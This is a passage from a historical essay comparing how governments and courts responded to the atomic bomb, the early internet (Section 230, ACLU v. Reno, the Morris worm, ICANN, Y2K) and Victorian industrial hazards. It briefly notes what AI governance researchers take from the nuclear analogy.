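On 6 August 1945 the American public and nearly all of Congress learned that their government had spent about $2 billion on an atomic bomb and had used it on Hiroshima. Nathan and his colleagues had needed to convince only a small circle of officials and officers, who already had most of the production figures. Voters and legislators had to judge a weapon they had known nothing about. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people wondered how long the bomb had taken to develop, who had worked on it and where, and why it had been secret.

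### The Smyth Report

The government published an official account, known as the Smyth Report, on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Before the attacks, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Army programme that built the bomb, the Manhattan Project, had asked the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it.

Groves and Smyth (1945) explained in the opening pages of the *Smyth Report* that military security ruled out the full story but allowed an administrative history and the basic science. In the bookshop version, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth did not expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb worked, so he wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain it to everyone else. According to *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's (1972) study for Congress, officials also hoped the report would head off wild speculation and reduce the pressure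 from scientists to release everything.

Smyth's report was mostly about physics. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* points out that the physics was the easier part, and that he left out most of the chemistry, engineering and metallurgy that made the bomb work. Few readers noticed the omissions, and some accused him of giving away too much. He paid a $2 copyright fee so that anyone could reprint the text. Project scientists could now discuss whatever was in the report but risked prosecution if they went further.

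Smyth's report became the common text for debate in the United States and later at the United Nations. It had a serious weakness as a reference point, because nobody outside the project could check it or find out what was missing. The Franklin Institute's boiler experiments, by contrast, could be repeated by other engineers.

### Who should control atomic energy?

The first fight was over the May–Johnson bill, named after its sponsors in the House and Senate. Advisers to the War Department had begun drafting it before Hiroshima, and President Harry Truman endorsed it on 3 October 1945. The bill would have created a commission with sole control of atomic materials, plants, patents and technical information. Military officers could have held the commission's two most powerful full-time posts, and anyone who disclosed its information would have faced heavy penalties.

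Groves supported the bill, as did Bush and Conant of OSRD. They testified that only government control could prevent misuse. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the leading physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer also found it acceptable, with some misgivings. But many scientists at the project's laboratories in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were angry. Those at Oak Ridge wanted to exchange information freely again now that the war was over, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex.

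Representative Andrew May allowed one day of hearings. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington to protest. They argued that strict secrecy would keep young scientists out of the field, and that the commission could use its own security rules to hide its decisions from criticism. They founded a federation with a small office and one secretary, and won support from the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

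May added a second day of hearings on his bill, and Truman later withdrew his support for it. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut then persuaded the Senate to set up a special committee, which spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics before drafting a law. On 20 December McMahon introduced a bill that gave control to full-time civilian commissioners. Groves thought it weak on security. According to Atomic Archive, he also objected to civilian custody of the weapons and believed that part-time posts would attract more eminent people.

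Early in 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had passed on atomic information, which strengthened the case for secrecy. The Senate added a Military Liaison Committee to the atomic energy bill and passed it on 1 June. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August, after nearly a year of negotiation and drafts, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

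Five civilian commissioners took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. They controlled the production of weapons and of fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split to release energy. The President could order them to hand weapons to the armed forces, and a new joint committee of Congress oversaw their work. Congress substantially rewrote the law in 1954, according to the National Academies Press's *The McMahon Act*.

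### What secrecy did to public knowledge

The scientists won civilian control but lost much of the argument about secrecy. The Act created a category of "restricted data" covering weapons and fissionable materials, and set punishments for passing it on to harm the United States or help another country. It also barred Americans from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. This ended Britain's hopes of continuing its wartime partnership with the United States. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the restrictions on sharing, which is fair only in comparison with the May–Johnson bill.

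Secrecy also encouraged many people to think, mistakenly, that the bomb was a single secret the United States could keep, although competent physicists everywhere knew the basic science. Wu quotes a 1948 State Department publication on how this idea affected opinion polls. Fewer people approved of international control when the question also mentioned "bomb secrets."

Officials were not much better informed about the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1945 Bush and Conant had estimated that it would need three or four years to build one, while Groves thought twenty more likely. A 1946 note records Secretary of State James Byrnes's impression that the Soviets knew little about atomic energy.

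### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The international effort began with more agreement than the domestic one. The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control in November 1945, and the Soviet Union joined them in December. On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission without a dissenting vote. The Assembly asked it for proposals on eliminating atomic weapons and on safeguards "by way of inspection and other means", but nobody had yet shown that safeguards could work.

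Dean Acheson of the State Department chaired a committee to prepare the American position. It appointed five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a government power company. They included Oppenheimer and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, recalled that they had begun with very different views and expected only to list alternatives. After about a month of visiting plants and questioning experts, they agreed on the essentials of a plan. They thought others who went through the same process might also agree.

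They started with the obvious scheme, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. It failed because peaceful and military work followed mostly the same steps. A reactor that generated power could also make plutonium for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Able scientists would avoid such dreary police work, and inspectors could not look for a type of factory they had never heard of. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

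The consultants' solution relied on the fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Thorium could also yield an explosive, but only with the help of uranium, so a country without uranium could not make a bomb. Rich uranium deposits occurred only in special geological conditions.

They therefore divided the field by activity. An international Atomic Development Authority would own and run everything dangerous, which meant mining uranium, producing bomb material and researching explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running small research reactors. A uranium mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light", whatever they planned to do with the ore. Similarly, Britain's fixed mill hours of 1853 had made offences easier to prove.

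The Authority would also do its own research, so that its staff could recognise new ways of cheating. The consultants expected that if a country seized one of the Authority's plants, other governments would have about a year before that country had enough bombs to be a serious threat.

Some of the plan's technical claims were shaky. To let countries run larger power reactors, the consultants relied on "denaturing", or adding something to the fuel that would make it useless for bombs but still usable for power. The public questioned this so quickly that Groves asked a group of project scientists to assess it, as the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) announced twelve days after the plan's publication. In 1972 Wu wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice, and that uranium had turned up in places where experts had not expected it. Without denaturing,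 the plan could still have separated dangerous activities from safe ones, but fewer would have counted as safe.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch brought in other men from business and banking, including Ferdinand Eberstadt, who had designed the Controlled Materials Plan. The consultants and Acheson's committee declined to keep working under him, partly because they wanted to be free to criticise him.

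Baruch thought the consultants had produced only a warning system. Lilienthal agreed that it was one, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible. Baruch wanted punishment to be guaranteed, but under the UN Charter any of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council, so he proposed removing the veto over punishment for violations. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) judges that this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. After mining executives objected, Baruch also replaced international ownership of mines with a vaguer "dominion" over ores.

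Baruch presented his plan in a speech on 14 June 1946 (reprinted in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, made his own proposal, which called for the "destruction of existing stores of atomic weapons" (quoted in a diplomatic telegram, Smith, 1946).

| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority runs them all | The Authority has "dominion", in a form that varies by place | No specific provision |
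| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they make | No specific provision |
| Response to a violation | Governments decide after the warning | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Each country passes its own laws, and the veto stays |
| American bombs | Production stops at some stage, on a date left open | Production stops and disposal begins once controls and penalties are in force | Every country destroys its bombs within three months of the agreement |
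| Checking compliance | Limited inspection, mainly for illegal mining | Inspection with free access | A committee studies possible methods |

The two governments disagreed most clearly about what should come first. The Americans wanted a working control system before they gave up any bombs, while the Soviets wanted a ban first. An immediate ban would have required the United States to disarm and trust a system that did not exist. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and stop its own bomb programme while the United States kept its weapons. The United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the next six months.

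### Was agreement within reach?

The best evidence that atomic energy could be effectively controlled comes from the UN commission's scientists, who concluded in the autumn of 1946 that nothing in the available scientific facts suggested that such control was technologically impossible. But they had deliberately set politics aside, and most of their information came from the Smyth Report and the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The Soviet member called that information "limited and incomplete" and considered the conclusions hypothetical. On 31 December the full commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on the American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

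Some historians think better diplomacy could have closed the gap. Before leaving office in September 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had suggested approaching the Soviets early and openly. In 1947 the Soviets proposed letting the control agency decide "appropriate cases" by majority vote. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, believed the Americans should have explored the offer. Wu blames Baruch's stubbornness for this missed chance, although by her own account he had already resigned after the vote in December.

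Soviet objections went beyond the veto. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said that the proposed inspection violated national sovereignty. Inspectors would have seen how badly the war had damaged Soviet industry, which the government wanted to hide. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, whose government was already building a bomb, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that agreement was possible or even desirable.

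The United States also came to depend more on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, because its own Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. Dropping Baruch's veto clause would probably have prolonged the talks, but rivalry better explains why they failed. The two governments could accept the same physics and still not know what they most needed to know, which was how far the other's programme had advanced and whether the other would keep its word. The talks stopped in November 1949, two months after Truman announced that the Soviets had tested a bomb.

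### What AI researchers take from the bomb

AI governance researchers often return to these events, some to support international limits on AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz covers, see the years after 1944 as a rare period in which leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Boudreaux and colleagues see the Baruch Plan as a warning that rivals will not accept a plan that appears to lock in one country's lead.

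Ord argues that an AI developer could not count on secrecy to gain much time for safety work, noting that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust needed for cooperation.

Critics object that the technologies are too different. The bomb had one main use and governments controlled it from the start, while AI has thousands of uses and private companies lead its development. Hiroshima also gave everyone the same evidence of the danger, and AI has had no equivalent event. The consultants' method depended on uranium, a scarce physical material. Some researchers think advanced computer chips could serve the same purpose for AI, but chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect. Once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it, which has no direct nuclear parallel.

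Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where the cases differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since similarities and differences both count in its favour. Claims about AI therefore need their own evidence, especially as the Baruch Plan is only a single case.

### One year at home and more than twenty abroad

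Americans settled who would control the bomb domestically within a year of Hiroshima. This was the shortest recovery lag of the cases so far, though the Atomic Energy Act dealt with authority over a weapon rather than the cause of an accident, and no one can measure whether it reduced the danger. Congress could overrule Groves, and he had to hand over the bombs. Congress could also give supporters of civilian and military control part of what they wanted, by putting civilians in charge of the weapons and letting the President release them to the armed forces.

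Ten members of the UN commission could outvote the Soviet Union, but their vote would not bind it. A treaty of 1963 restricted nuclear tests, but no worldwide treaty limited which countries could have the bomb until the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1968, and the treaty let all of them keep their weapons.

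## How did courts and officials come to terms with the early internet?

Unlike the atomic bomb, which governments controlled from the start, the internet was controlled by nobody by the 1990s. It began in 1969 as ARPANET, an experiment by the US Defense Department's research agency, and grew as universities, companies and individuals connected their own computers using shared data formats. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Reno* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania recorded that fewer than 300 computers were linked in 1981, fewer than 90,000 in 1989 and more than 9.4 million by 1996, when as many as 40 million people could use the internet.

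American law had different rules for each older medium, so a case could depend on which one a judge thought the internet resembled.

| Comparison | Legal consequence | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Responsible for a libel it prints, as if it had written it | A New York court, about the online service Prodigy in 1995 |
| Bookshop or library | Responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, about the libel | A federal court, about the online service CompuServe in 1991 |
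| Broadcaster | Government may penalise indecent material that would be lawful in print | The Justice Department, about the internet in 1996 |
| Telephone | Government may not ban indecent messages for adults | A federal judge, about the internet in 1996 |

### Bookshop or newspaper?

CompuServe sold its subscribers access to thousands of publications and more than 150 discussion forums. One forum carried *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalists. The owners of Skuttlebut, a new competitor to *Rumorville*, sued CompuServe for libel. They claimed that in April 1990 the newsletter had published false statements about Skuttlebut, including that it was a "start-up scam". Seltzer's *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* reprints much of the ruling in this case, *Cubby v. CompuServe*, along with the main cases that followed.

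The judge decided in 1991 that CompuServe was in essence an electronic library. CompuServe had hired another company to manage the forum, and that company had a contract with the newsletter's publisher, whose text went online as soon as he uploaded it. The Supreme Court had held in 1959 that the law could not expect a bookseller to know the contents of every book in the shop, and the judge thought CompuServe was in the same position. Skuttlebut's owners had no evidence that CompuServe knew about the statements, so they lost. The lawyer Mike Godwin pointed out that the ruling left open what would happen to an operator who did know.

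Prodigy presented itself as a family service with standards like a newspaper's. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete messages that broke its guidelines. In October 1994 an unidentified user wrote on Prodigy's financial discussion board that a share offering by the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont was a "major criminal fraud". The firm sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the Supreme Court of New York, a trial court despite its name, ruled that Prodigy was a publisher.

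Ain wrote that he fully agreed with the earlier ruling and that bulletin boards should generally count as bookshops or libraries, but that Prodigy had lost that status by choosing to edit. Together, the two rulings made it legally safer for a service to remove nothing than to try to remove the worst messages. Prodigy's users posted 60,000 messages a day, more than its staff could read, and the company would now be responsible for whatever they missed. Ain replied that customers who wanted a family service might pay enough to cover the risk.

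That October, Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop its $200 million suit and not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the ruling overturned, according to *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995). Congress was already working on a law that would replace the ruling.

### Section 230

In February 1996 Congress passed Section 230 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Courts no longer had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop, because they could not treat it as the publisher or speaker of what someone else had posted. A service was also not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considered objectionable. Prodigy could now edit its boards with no more legal risk than CompuServe took by leaving its forums alone. The protection did not extend to federal crimes or intellectual property.

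Kenneth Zeran soon experienced the drawbacks of this solution. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack, and gave Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, complained to AOL the same day, but more advertisements appeared, and by 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He never sued whoever posted the advertisements, and said that AOL's poor records had made it impossible to identify the person.

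A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran had told it about the messages. The ruling answered Godwin's question in the companies' favour. The judges reasoned that if a complaint made a service liable, the service would delete whatever people complained about, whether or not it was false. Seltzer notes that later courts almost universally followed this reading.

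The recovery lag was just under six years, from the *Rumorville* statements to Section 230. But the new rule mainly settled who was not responsible, and Zeran was left without a remedy even though the law was clear.

### Agreed facts about the internet

The criminal provisions of the same Act were meant to protect children. They made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" material to someone known to be under 18 or to display "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it. President Clinton signed the Act on 8 February 1996, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in Philadelphia the same day. A week later a judge suspended the indecency provision because it was too vague. The government then promised not to prosecute anyone until a three-judge court had ruled. Librarians, AOL and other companies brought a second suit, and the court heard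 the two together.

*Decision in ACLU v. Reno trial* (1996), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, says both sides insisted on extensive hearings because they thought the judges needed to understand the internet before deciding the legal questions. The two sides also agreed on a written description of how the internet worked, which became the first 48 of the court's 123 findings of fact. It explained, for example, that a message from Washington to Palo Alto might go through Chicago or, if that route failed, through Atlanta. It also described newsgroups, chat and web links, and explained why no single organisation could control everything online.

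Many witnesses gave their main evidence in writing, so the judges could spend most of the five days of hearings on cross-examination. According to an ACLU chronology (1997), on the first day the president of a software company took the judges on a live tour of the internet and showed them how her program blocked unsuitable sites.

The remaining findings covered disputed matters, most importantly whether a website could tell an adult from a child. British mill inspectors had found this hard even in person. The Act excused people who restricted access by checking credit cards or issuing adult passwords. The full decision, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains why few could use this defence. Visa and Mastercard did not think the internet was secure enough for checking cards. One author who sold books online paid an agency $1 for each check. The Critical Path AIDS Project,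 which had one full-time and one part-time employee, received 3,300 hits a day, so at that price checks could have cost it up to about $100,000 a month.

Newsgroups, chat rooms and mailing lists had no reliable way of checking users' ages. The government's own expert, the computer scientist Dan Olsen, largely agreed. He proposed that authors tag indecent material "-L18" so that software could block it. He had devised the tag for the hearing, and no browser recognised it. Authors abroad would also have had to use it, since perhaps 40 per cent or more of the material online came from outside the United States.

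On 11 June 1996, four months after Clinton signed the Act, the three judges unanimously blocked the disputed provisions. They adopted a single set of facts, but each wrote a separate opinion. Chief Judge Dolores Sloviter compared the internet to the telephone because users had to take deliberate steps to find something. Judge Stewart Dalzell thought that each medium needed its own rules and that the government's power over broadcasting came from the shortage of radio frequencies. Judge Ronald Buckwalter wrote at length about the law's vagueness. In *Protecting the Worldwide Conversation*, Wallace observed that courts usually botch their first case about a new medium, and praised these judges for learning the technical details.

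The findings gave judges with different legal theories, and lawyers on opposite sides, the same description of the technology to argue from. They also helped on appeal, because higher courts normally accept a trial court's findings unless they are clearly wrong. Christopher Hansen, an ACLU lawyer, said the findings left his side "in an excellent position" to explain the internet to the Supreme Court.

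The Supreme Court struck down the provisions on 26 June 1997, less than seventeen months after they became law. Two justices agreed with the result but dissented in part, so the ACLU gives the vote as 7–2 and the Media Coalition as 9–0. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), the justices relied on the trial court's finding that most non-commercial speakers could not afford age checks, and they saw no evidence that the checks would stop minors from posing as adults.

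Unlike the Franklin Institute's 1837 findings on the strength of boiler iron, these findings could go out of date. Card companies were already developing ways to verify cards online while the judges were hearing the case. In 1998 Congress passed a narrower law aimed at commercial websites, and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that it was probably unconstitutional too. The Court accepted a finding that filtering software on a family's computer was less burdensome than age checks and might work better. That finding was five years old by then, and the Court sent the case back partly so that both sides could update the evidence.

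### What *Paxton* changed

In 2023 Texas required commercial websites to verify their visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. Sites could check government identification or transaction records. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the requirement 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

The justices disagreed about how strictly to test the law. In 1997 and 2004 the Court had used strict scrutiny, which requires a government to show that a law serves a compelling purpose in the least restrictive way. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, instead used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important purpose without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. He reasoned that states could already keep such material from children, and that shops commonly asked for proof of age. He concluded that adults'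 right to see the material did not include a right to avoid the age check.

Thomas did not overrule the 1997 decision. He treated the Communications Decency Act as a ban because websites at the time often had no effective way to check ages, which made the Act's defence "illusory". The Court used the findings that had helped the ACLU win as a reason to limit the earlier decision to the technology of the 1990s.

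Under the new test, better evidence about filters could also no longer defeat an age-check law by itself. In 2004 the government lost largely because filters might protect children while burdening adults less. In 2025 the majority said that Texas could require age checks even if filters were equally or more effective.

In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wanted to keep strict scrutiny, although she thought the Texas law might well pass it. She argued that people would hesitate to give a website information about themselves and what they watched, because the operator might sell it or be hacked. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a law review casenote, criticises the majority for tolerating state paternalism.

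*Paxton* clearly allows states to require age checks for material that is obscene for minors, and more than twenty states had passed such laws by August 2025. The Congressional Research Service thought the ruling's effect on other material was less certain. In 2011 the Court had struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because violent speech is not legally obscene. *Paxton* also did not settle whether a state could restrict minors' access to social media as a whole.

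### The Morris worm

Programmers explained the internet's first big security failure within days, without waiting for a court or a new law. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread through flaws in common software and by guessing weak passwords. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it copied itself anyway, in case an administrator had faked the result. Copies accumulated until many computers slowed to a standstill. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers out of 60,000 started as a guess that the worm had reached about a tenth of the network.

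Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analyzed the worm and found ways to stop it within about a day. Telling people how was harder because many administrators had disconnected their computers for safety and could no longer receive email, and nobody was responsible for coordinating a response.

Later that month, the Defense Department's research agency set up the first computer emergency response team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone could report an attack to it at any hour. Its staff examined each report, worked with the software's maker on a fix, and published an advisory describing the flaw and the fix. Like the British railway inspectors before 1889, they could not make anyone follow their advice. Other organisations set up similar teams. In 1999 the non-profit company MITRE began giving publicly known flaws standard numbers, so that people using different security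 products could tell when they were discussing the same flaw.

A jury convicted Morris in January 1990, about fourteen months after programmers had worked out what the worm did. Administrators had needed that explanation long before the trial settled his guilt.

Better information did not make attacks rarer. CERT counted 132 incidents in 1989, 2,412 in 1995 and 137,529 in 2003. It then stopped publishing the figure because automated attacks had become so common that the count was of little use. The internet had grown enormously and more people knew where to report attacks, so these figures cannot show whether the average computer became safer.

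### Who decides who gets a name?

A domain name, such as example.com, is a readable label that computers translate into a numerical address. For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, oversaw the assignment of names and numbers under government research contracts. The company Network Solutions registered names ending in .com under an agreement with the National Science Foundation, and in 1995 it began charging $50 a year for each one.

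Engineers had treated a domain name as an address that went to whoever asked first. As businesses went online, they saw domain names as trademarks, and objected when strangers registered their names and offered to sell them back.

It was also unclear who had the authority to settle this. In 1997 a committee of internet and trademark organisations, with Postel's support, proposed seven new endings to compete with .com. Network Solutions opposed the plan, and the US government did not accept the committee's authority. In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of the root servers, which hold the master list of endings, to copy the list from his computer instead of Network Solutions', and eight did. Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser on internet policy, told him to reverse the change, which Postel called a test.

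That June the Commerce Department asked the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to take over. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California in September and signed an agreement with the department in November.

In 1999 ICANN adopted a procedure for disputed domain names. A trademark owner has to prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Independent panels usually decide from written arguments within a few months, and either side can still go to court. People have to accept the procedure when they register a name, which makes it enforceable. Congress passed a law against bad-faith registration the same year, but ICANN's procedure also worked when the two sides were in different countries.

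ICANN had more trouble showing that it deserved this power. Internet users had not elected its first directors, and other governments objected that the United States kept the final say over changes to the master list, a role it gave up only in 2016. Although ICANN was a private organisation, it could not have taken over without the Commerce Department's support.

### The year 2000 fault

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. The deadline was fixed, so officials did not have to argue about when they would need to act. US agencies identified their essential systems and tracked them through the same five stages: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. Congress could then compare the readiness of a benefits system with that of air traffic control, and a House subcommittee gave the agencies letter grades.

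Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. The Commerce Department had estimated their cost in the United States at about $100 billion. Sceptics, including the economist John Quiggin, noted that countries and small businesses that had prepared much less also had few problems. Defenders replied that these countries and businesses relied less on old, complicated systems and benefited from repairs that software makers had already made for other customers. The danger was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave some of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But we can't judge from a few such failures how much of the $100 billion was well spent.

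### Did self-regulation work?

On 1 July 1997, five days after the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions, the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, the product of work led by Magaziner. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid unnecessary restrictions and keep any necessary rules simple and predictable. Clinton also told the Commerce Department that day to privatise the domain name system, which led to the creation of ICANN.

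Defenders credit this approach with the growth of the American internet industry. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that light rules on liability, copyright and privacy had helped American companies overtake their foreign competitors. But the number of connected computers had more than doubled every year between 1993 and 1996, according to the Philadelphia court's figures, so the 1997 policy cannot have started the growth, though it may have helped sustain it. Congress wrote in Section 230 that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", and the Framework continued that approach. The United States also had plentiful investment, strong computer science departments and cheap local telephone calls, so the policy's effect is hard to isolate.

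Privacy protection on the early web was poor. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 1,400 websites. More than 85 per cent collected personal information, but only 14 per cent of the commercial sites in its main sample told visitors anything about what they did with it. Congress passed a law that year to protect the online privacy of children under 13. Privacy notices then became much more common, but in 2000 only 20 per cent of the sites in a new sample at least partly met all four of the Commission's basic standards (notice, choice, access and security). A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a general law on online privacy, but Congress did not pass one in the next 25 years.

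Critics also blame the policy for leaving people like Zeran without help. The European Union's law of 2000 is closer to what he wanted. A service that stores other people's material can lose its protection if it learns that something is illegal and does not act quickly to remove it. Congress had adopted a similar rule for copyright in 1998. Large American platforms have operated under both rules, so the appeals court was probably wrong that responding to complaints would be an "impossible burden". It was right to warn that services would remove lawful material, which they often do after a complaint.

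## What did the recoveries have in common, and what caused them?

In the table, an asterisk marks a date that historians could reasonably dispute.

| Case | First serious harm | Agreed account of the cause | Enforceable rule | Measured effect | Recovery lag | Main reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British factories | 1796* | 1833* | 1844* | 1838, from unreliable ages* | 48 years, or 37 to the 1833 Act | Certificate of a child's age |
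| American steamboats | 1816 | 1836–37* | January 1853 | 1853 | 36 years | Water-pressure test |
| British railways | 1840 | By 1871* | 1889 | No figures for the Act itself | 49 years | Published accident report |
| US war production | January 1942 | October 1942 | April or July 1943* | No figures for the plan itself | 15 to 18 months | Total that industry could produce |
| Atomic bomb | August 1945* | August 1945* | August 1946 | Not measurable | 1 year at home, more than 20 abroad | Smyth Report |
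| Early internet | April 1990 | June 1996* | February 1996 | No figures | Just under 6 years | A court's findings of fact |

The internet fits the scheme worst. Congress passed Section 230 four months before the Philadelphia court published its findings, which concerned another part of the same Act.

Ignorance explains only part of the long lags. Engineers took about twenty years to explain boiler explosions, and Congress then took another sixteen to put an effective rule into force. The three twentieth-century lags are much shorter, but this does not show that institutions had learned to act faster. The federal government already had control of the bomb and the power to ration metal. The twentieth century also produced leaded petrol, which stayed on sale somewhere in the world for 98 years.

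### MacDonagh's model

The historian Oliver MacDonagh thought that Victorian reforms followed a common pattern, which he drew largely from the laws that protected emigrants on passenger ships (*The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, 1958). First, someone exposes an evil that the public finds intolerable. Parliament passes a law against it, but the law is weak and people evade it. The government then appoints inspectors, who see the evil every day and report that they need wider powers and a better law. Eventually the inspectors win the discretion to adjust the rules as they learn.

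MacDonagh called the appointment of inspectors "a step of immense, if unforeseen, consequences" (quoted in *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875*, 1982). One reason is that inspectors can act before anyone gets hurt. MacDonagh cites the legal writer J. Willis, who observed that the common law "waits for you to commit the sin and then pounces".

The boldest part of the model is the idea that nobody has to plan any of this. Each step creates the demand for the next, so that government grows "beyond the control or comprehension of anyone in particular". Dunkley (1980), in *Emigration and the State, 1803–1842*, re-examined the case of the emigrant ships and found plenty of pressure from outside the government. A. C. Buchanan, a merchant who traded between Londonderry and North America, lobbied for a passenger law in 1827 and 1828. In 1832 an epidemic killed a tenth of Quebec's population,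 and people there protested about immigration and lax enforcement of the law. Liverpool's mayor also wrote to ministers, who posted an officer to the port in May 1833. Once in place, though, such officers behaved much as MacDonagh described. By Dunkley's own account, they pushed their superiors into proposing a more sweeping Act in 1842 than the superiors had intended.

Other critics thought MacDonagh neglected ideas, especially those of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who judged laws by how much happiness they produced. Parris (1960), in a reply also called *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, found it strange that MacDonagh warned readers that ideas unconsciously influence historians but overlooked that they could influence officials in the same way. Parris agreed with MacDonagh that inspectors were important.

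Jenifer Hart objected on logical grounds that no case could count against the model. If a terrible condition brings no reform, a defender can always reply that people evidently tolerated it, so it was not intolerable.

Of these cases, British factory law follows the order of the stages most closely. Parliament passed several weak laws before it appointed inspectors in 1833, and one of them, Leonard Horner, then sent ministers draft bills. But Parliament reversed the last stage in 1844, when it took away the inspectors' powers to make rules and try cases. Railway inspectors also asked for stronger laws, but mostly didn't get them until the Armagh disaster. On American rivers, the weak first law of 1838 already provided for inspectors, and the knowledge behind the 1852 Act came largely from the Franklin Institute.

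The three twentieth-century cases barely fit MacDonagh's model. Economists, scientists, legislators and judges established the facts without relying on a corps of inspectors. However, MacDonagh meant the model mainly for Britain between 1825 and 1875, so these cases are better evidence of how far it extends than of whether he was right.

### The boilers that Britain did not inspect

British boilers on land are a fairer test, which were most dangerous in the years MacDonagh had in mind. Bartrip reports in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that recorded explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. Between 1863 and 1868 they killed 390 people, while 244 railway passengers were killed. Parliament had already legislated on the boilers of trains and passenger steamships, but in 1890 it still did not require anyone to inspect factory boilers. An 1882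 Act only let the Board of Trade hold an inquiry after an explosion.

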